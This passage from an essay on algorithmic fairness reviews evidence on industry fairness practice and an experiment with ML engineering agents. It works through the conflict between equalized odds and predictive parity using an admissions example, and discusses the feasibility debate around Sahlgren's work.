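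Much more evidence is now available. In August 2026, Deng, Balayn and colleagues published *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies of industry practitioners that had appeared by August 2025. They found progress since the early studies, in which many developers had never tested a model for fairness and those who had often did so after a public scandal. Since 2023, more developers have described regular in-house testing. Many now use toolkits such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, which few knew well before 2022.

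The tools are still hard to apply, even though they are more widely used. More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training for this work. Some users of fairness toolkits did not understand how the metrics differed. In one 2023 study, many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without knowing what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair.

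More than 100 papers report that tools and guidelines are too abstract for real development work. Toolkits mostly test a model's predictions and give little help with earlier steps such as labelling data or choosing features. General tools also need a lot of adaptation. In finance, for example, developers have to account for the industry's own definitions of discrimination and restrictions on collecting demographic data. Only 19 of the 161 papers proposed a tool or process for a particular application, domain or stage of development.

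These findings fit Sahlgren's view that both frameworks and users fall short, but they also reveal a problem he mentions only briefly. Nearly all the papers describe a lack of support from employers, who put product development first and leave too little time and staff for fairness work. A developer with no time to test her model fails the Ability requirement, so she faces an action-guidance gap. Her employer may be able to give her the time but unwilling to. Since Sahlgren's definition excludes mere unwillingness, the same failure counts as a gap for the developer but not for the company.

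The review gives stronger evidence that these difficulties are common than that Sahlgren's remedies would work. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. A developer who complains that a guideline is too abstract might need a better guideline or more training, and an interview may not reveal which. The number of papers that mention a problem doesn't show how many developers have it. Only nine papers included participants from Asia, and most papers studied older kinds of machine learning rather than generative AI.

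A smaller survey, *From Awareness to Action* (Altamirano, Portegies and Ghebreab, 2026), found similar problems outside industry, among 73 people in the Netherlands who use machine learning in public health research. Only 14% had used fairness metrics to assess bias, about 70% had little or no access to training in fairness, and 81% did little or no monitoring. Yet 84% would accept a small or moderate loss of accuracy for fairness, so indifference is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, so the percentages can't be generalized to the whole field.

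### More detailed instructions for AI agents

In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) directly varied the level of detail in the instructions, but they tested AI agents rather than human developers. They asked two agents, AIDE and MLZero, to build models that detect skin cancer from photographs. The simplest of the four instructions did not mention fairness. The second asked the agent to be fair towards different skin tones, the third specified a metric, and the fourth also suggested debiasing methods. Each agent attempted the task seven times with each instruction.

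More specific instructions changed what the agents did. AIDE never measured fairness or tried to improve it with the first two instructions, but it did so in three of seven attempts with the third and in all seven with the fourth. However, the resulting models were no fairer. For the darkest skin tones, they were often barely better than chance at telling malignant from benign lesions, and giving those images more weight in training did not help. Human experts wrote models that were both more accurate and fairer, so better results were possible.

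Sahlgren's account would predict this result if the instructions had fixed a problem with Determinacy but left one with Ability. But the experiment covered only one task, and the agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are far behind the best systems of late 2026. Newer agents might do much better with the same instructions.

### Rules and reflection

Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, object to the demand for "clearly actionable ethical rules" when its purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI or win people's trust. They think such rules tend to reduce ethics to another technical task, and they worry that handing ethics over to outside experts does the same. They would rather developers and people with relevant knowledge or experience work out together, with organised support, what a principle means in their setting.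 Jonathan Hankins, who reviewed the article for the Bassetti Foundation, explains that Herzog and Blank want developers to treat this work as part of their profession.

A numerical limit illustrates their worry. If the framework permits any gap below 8 points, Emily can approve model B without thinking about what a 6-point gap means for applicants. But Sahlgren accepts that even the most detailed framework may leave users with moral judgements to make in context.

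Shared reflection seems the better approach to the question of social class, where Emily needs to hear from the college and its applicants before she can decide what her job requires. It helps less with missing data, because discussion cannot reveal how the rejected applicants would have done.

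## Fairness criteria that cannot all be met, and the response to Sahlgren's work

Some of Emily's difficulties would remain even if she had complete data and all the training she needed. If her framework requires both equalized odds and predictive parity, she may have no realistic way to build a model that satisfies it.

### Why equalized odds and predictive parity conflict

In a new example, 100 people apply from each of two groups, and Emily knows how each applicant would do at college. The base rate is 60% in group a and 30% in group b. In both groups, her model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%.

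| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed | 60 | 30 |
| Would succeed, and the model predicts success | 48 | 24 |
| Would fail | 40 | 70 |
| Would fail, but the model predicts success | 8 | 14 |
| All predictions of success | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those predictions that are correct | 86% | 63% |

The model meets equalized odds exactly but fails predictive parity by 23 percentage points. Group b has more people who would fail and fewer who would succeed, so mistaken passes make up a larger share of its passes.

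Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these quantities within any one group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate and TPR is the true positive rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of positive predictions that are correct. In a group of N people, there are TPR × p × N true positives and FPR × (1 − p) × N false positives, so the ratio of false to true positives is (FPR × (1 − p))/(TPR × p). This ratio is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, and setting the two expressions equal gives the equation.

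For positive predictions to be equally reliable in both groups, with the same true positive rate, Emily needs a false positive rate in group b of 0.3/0.7 × 1/6 × 0.8, or about 5.7%. The model could then wrongly pass only 4 of the 70 would-be failures in group b, compared with 8 of the 40 in group a. She could instead make the predictions for group a less reliable, but the model would have to pass 28 of those 40 to bring reliability down to 63%.

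The equation allows one exception to Sahlgren's claim that the two criteria conflict whenever base rates differ and the model makes mistakes. A model that passes no would-be failures and exactly half of the would-be successes in each group makes many mistakes but meets both criteria. Many later papers use a stronger criterion called sufficiency, which also requires negative predictions to be equally reliable across groups. This model would fail it, since 43% of the people it rejected from group a would have succeeded, compared with 18% in group b. The same papers usually call equalized odds "separation".

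Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equally reliable high-risk scores for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

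A gap in false positive rates between two groups can matter a great deal to the people affected. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives defendants rated high-risk the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average sentences then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If the minimum is 2 years, the maximum is 10 years, and the gap is 20 percentage points, the averages differ by 1.6 years.

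Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions. The first, calibration, is that the probabilities are accurate within each group. The second is that people who would succeed get the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people who would fail. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. This holds however the scores are produced, so Emily's college would face the same problem if it went back to human admissions officers.

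### The slip in Sahlgren's definition

The article's formula for predictive parity is equal true positive rates, which Emily's model already satisfies, so under that formula the conflict disappears. Yet Sahlgren writes that her model cannot have both equal misprediction rates and equal true positive rates if academic performance differs between ethnic groups, which is false if taken literally. He repeats the formula in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute* (2024), a paper for the European Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness, although a table in that paper correctly defines positive predictive value, the quantity he needed.

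The standard definition of predictive parity fixes the mistake, since Sahlgren's argument needs only two plausible criteria that conflict under realistic conditions. But if a developer programmed the printed formula, every model that met equalized odds would pass her test for predictive parity, and she would never learn that positive predictions were much less reliable for group b. She would fail the Correctness requirement because of an error in the framework.

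### Does such a framework demand the impossible?

A framework that requires both criteria seems to violate Coherence, because the facts rule out what it prescribes, and Ability, because Emily cannot do it. Sahlgren points out that the criteria are mathematically compatible but cannot both be met in practice because groups differ and models make mistakes. The same framework could therefore satisfy Coherence at a college whose applicant groups succeed equally often and violate it at Emily's. Sahlgren treats Coherence as a requirement on the framework's content, but in this case whether the framework satisfies it depends on the applicants.

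Sahlgren accepts that the framework cannot guide Emily directly, but he thinks the problem is less severe than it looks. One reason is that the charge assumes an "absolutist" reading, on which only a model with no measured bias is permissible. He considers this reading uncommon, since most people would let a developer relax the criteria when no perfect model is available.

How far the criteria must be relaxed before they can all be met depends on the numbers. Suppose the framework allows each error rate to differ by 5 points between groups, and the model's performance for group a stays as it is. The best Emily can then do for group b is a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15%. Positive predictions for group b would be right about 71% of the time, still 15 points below group a. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a method can come close to meeting all three of their own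 conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Slightly looser criteria therefore won't help a college whose applicant groups have very different base rates.

Another option is to replace one of the criteria with a weaker one. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) considered a condition weaker than calibration: differences between the groups' average scores should match the differences between their base rates. They proved that even this condition conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) described another condition weaker than calibration, called Spanning, which keeps some of calibration's attractive properties and is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. So relaxing the criteria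 can work, but Emily's framework would have to specify which weaker condition to use and why it still counts as fairness.

### Steps that help one criterion and hurt the other

Sahlgren's other reason is that an unattainable pair of criteria can still guide Emily indirectly, as an ideal to work towards over time. He adds that she can use it to identify which biases to reduce in the models she can build now.

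This last claim is doubtful. The first row of the table below shows Emily's original model. In the other rows, the model passes fewer people from group b who would fail, and everything else stays the same.

| Would-be failures passed in group b | Gap in false positive rates | Gap in positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 70 | 0 points | 23 points |
| 9 of 70 | 7 points | 13 points |
| 4 of 70 | 14 points | 0 points |

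The models that come closer to predictive parity are further from equalized odds. The ideal model would have zeros in both columns, but knowing this doesn't help Emily decide which row is closest to it. The example also makes her choice easier than it would be in practice, because a stricter pass mark for group b would normally turn away some capable applicants too, creating a gap in false negative rates.

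Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, show that the problem is general. When the data reveal which group a person belongs to, relaxed versions of sufficiency and separation trade off along a Pareto frontier, where any gain in one means a loss in the other. A badly designed model may lie well short of that frontier. Its developer can then improve it in both respects, so "reduce both gaps" is useful advice until the model reaches the frontier.

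Emily can still get closer to meeting both criteria by improving the model's predictions or by reducing the difference in base rates. If better data raised the true positive rate to 90% and lowered the false positive rate to 10% in both groups, the gap in positive predictive value would shrink from 23 points to 14 while the error rates stayed equal. If better schooling raised group b's base rate from 30% to 45%, the gap would fall to 9 points with no change to the original model. These routes correspond to the two exceptions in the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, perfect prediction and equal base rates.

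Sahlgren has both routes in mind when he writes that technology and collective efforts to reduce differences in academic performance may one day make fairer models possible. His defence works for these long-term aims. But much of the advice it gives is for schools and governments, and it doesn't settle which of the three models in the table Emily should give the college. A rule that ranked the criteria would settle this, but it would then be giving her direct guidance.

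### From an ideal model to a better one

In *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, Sahlgren raises much of this objection himself. He quotes Fazelpour and Lipton's observation that matching an ideal in one respect may widen the gap in another. He also mentions the problem of the second best, which is that the best available arrangement may not satisfy an ideal's principles when one of the conditions the ideal assumes is missing. If base rates differ, for example, the best model for the college may meet neither criterion exactly.

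Sahlgren borrows from the debate in political philosophy over "ideal theory", which describes a fully just society, and "nonideal theory", which starts from less favourable conditions. He describes six nonideal approaches to fair machine learning, two of which develop his replies about unattainable criteria.

The comparativist approach follows the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argued that people can rank the available social arrangements without knowing what perfect justice would be. A developer who takes this approach compares the feasible models with one another and with the current decision process, instead of aiming for zero disparity. If the college's admissions officers currently do worse than all three of Emily's models on both measures, she has a good reason to recommend a change. To choose among the models, she still needs a way to weigh the two measures against each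 other.

The transitional approach keeps the ideal as a long-term target and treats debiasing as a series of steps towards it. Sahlgren requires each step to be permissible in itself, which requires an acceptable balance of benefits and drawbacks. The article's brief remarks on indirect guidance lack this condition. Developers also have to consider later effects, because some interventions that reduce a disparity now can later harm the group they were meant to help.

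A third approach concerns what people owe when others do not do their part. It is relevant to Emily because she did not create the difference in base rates. Sahlgren takes three possible answers from North. If the state neglects poorer schools, Emily's duty to applicants might stay the same, grow to include the state's share, or lapse. Sahlgren doesn't choose between them. He thinks ideal and nonideal approaches serve different purposes and can complement each other, but he warns that people who make a series of practical compromises may lose sight of the ideal.

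### Can fairness become feasible?

In *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, Sahlgren (2024) makes what he calls a cautiously optimistic case that both criteria can become attainable together in the long term, if people act collectively to remove the inequalities that affect local decisions.

The argument distinguishes hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, which rule an outcome out, from soft constraints, such as institutions, budgets and people's motives, which only make it less likely. No hard constraint prevents equal base rates, so the impossibility results don't prove that fairness can never be achieved. Sahlgren also distinguishes what is feasible now (synchronic feasibility) from what may become feasible later (diachronic feasibility). He suggests aiming for models that serve a local population, because base rates are easier to equalize there than across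 a whole society. On this view, a college that works with nearby schools has a better chance of equalizing base rates than the developers of a national admissions model.

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, had already attributed the impossibility to analysing each decision procedure in isolation. Green recommends "substantive algorithmic fairness", which also considers the social inequalities behind a decision and its consequences. Sahlgren likewise looks for a solution in the conditions that produce the data, but he keeps the two formal criteria as the goal.

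### The reply by Erman, Furendal and Möller

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025) reply to Sahlgren's feasibility paper, not the article on action-guidance. But much of their reply also applies to the article's defence of indirect guidance, which also relies on what may become possible later.

They agree that the debate needed the concept of feasibility. It can stop developers from pursuing goals that cannot be met together, and it encourages them to set priorities for each use. But they mainly argue that feasibility cannot do as much as Sahlgren hopes, because the hardest remaining questions are moral.

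The response begins with Sahlgren's local models. People can meet even very demanding ideals if they apply them narrowly enough, so it is unclear how much it matters that two criteria could be met in one restricted setting. It is also unclear when equal base rates are worth pursuing. A difference in base rates between men and women seems important, but a difference between people with different shoe sizes may not be. If base rates remain unequal, someone still has to decide whether to give up on the model or accept a second-best solution.

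Emily's college could misuse the local strategy. It might find that base rates are equal among applicants whose schools offered advanced courses, and restrict the model to them. The model might then be able to meet both criteria, but the college would have left out the applicants with the strongest complaint. Sahlgren wants to remove inequalities rather than choose a population that avoids them, but feasibility alone is no reason to prefer one method to the other.

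Erman and colleagues also think that soft constraints should not limit our principles too much. People once regarded the abolition of slavery and votes for women as infeasible, even impossible. If we propose only what now seems achievable, our principles may become too conservative, so it is sometimes better to give soft constraints less weight and keep an ambitious goal. This is a fair warning against lowering a fairness standard to suit current practice, but it hardly counts against Sahlgren's argument, which holds that an apparently impossible goal may be attainable and keeps it as a target.

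Their next objection is stronger. Soft constraints come in degrees, so the question remains how far we should go to overcome them. We might reasonably accept some inequality in base rates so that a model can serve more people, or accept less fairness now in exchange for more later. We can know that each option is feasible without knowing which is better.

Erman and colleagues then sketch a framework of their own, with two constraints on any principle of fairness or justice. The *functional constraint* requires a principle to suit what it is meant to regulate, which involves three considerations:

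- The kind of principle matters because justice is broader than fairness. A model with unequal base rates may still be the most just option if the other ways of deciding are worse.
- The kind of practice matters because different decisions call for different standards. Merit should count for a great deal in the appointment of a professor, but perhaps for less in the choice of who will lead a family business.
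- Timing matters because "later" could be next year or the distant future. They think Sahlgren's contrast between synchronic and diachronic feasibility overlooks everything in between.

The *fitness constraint* requires a principle to fit the other principles, values and factual claims that its supporters accept. If two commitments seem to conflict, supporters must give one up or show that the conflict is only apparent. This constraint is hard to meet for a framework that includes both equalized odds and predictive parity. Its creators could meet it by presenting the criteria as long-term aims that do not bind any current model, but they would then need another principle for current models.

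The reply ends with the point that a fairer system may be technically and economically feasible but still politically hard to achieve, because collective action involves people who have conflicting interests and ideologies and cannot be sure what a given regulation will do in the long run. This is a serious difficulty for Sahlgren's optimism, since equal base rates would require schools, colleges and governments to cooperate for years. Sahlgren responded in the same journal with the four-page *On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness* (2025).

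### Reception of the article itself

The article on action-guidance has attracted much less attention than this exchange, and no other author appears to have discussed it at length. Even the feasibility paper, *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, had only four Scopus citations as of March 2026, according to Tampere University's research portal.
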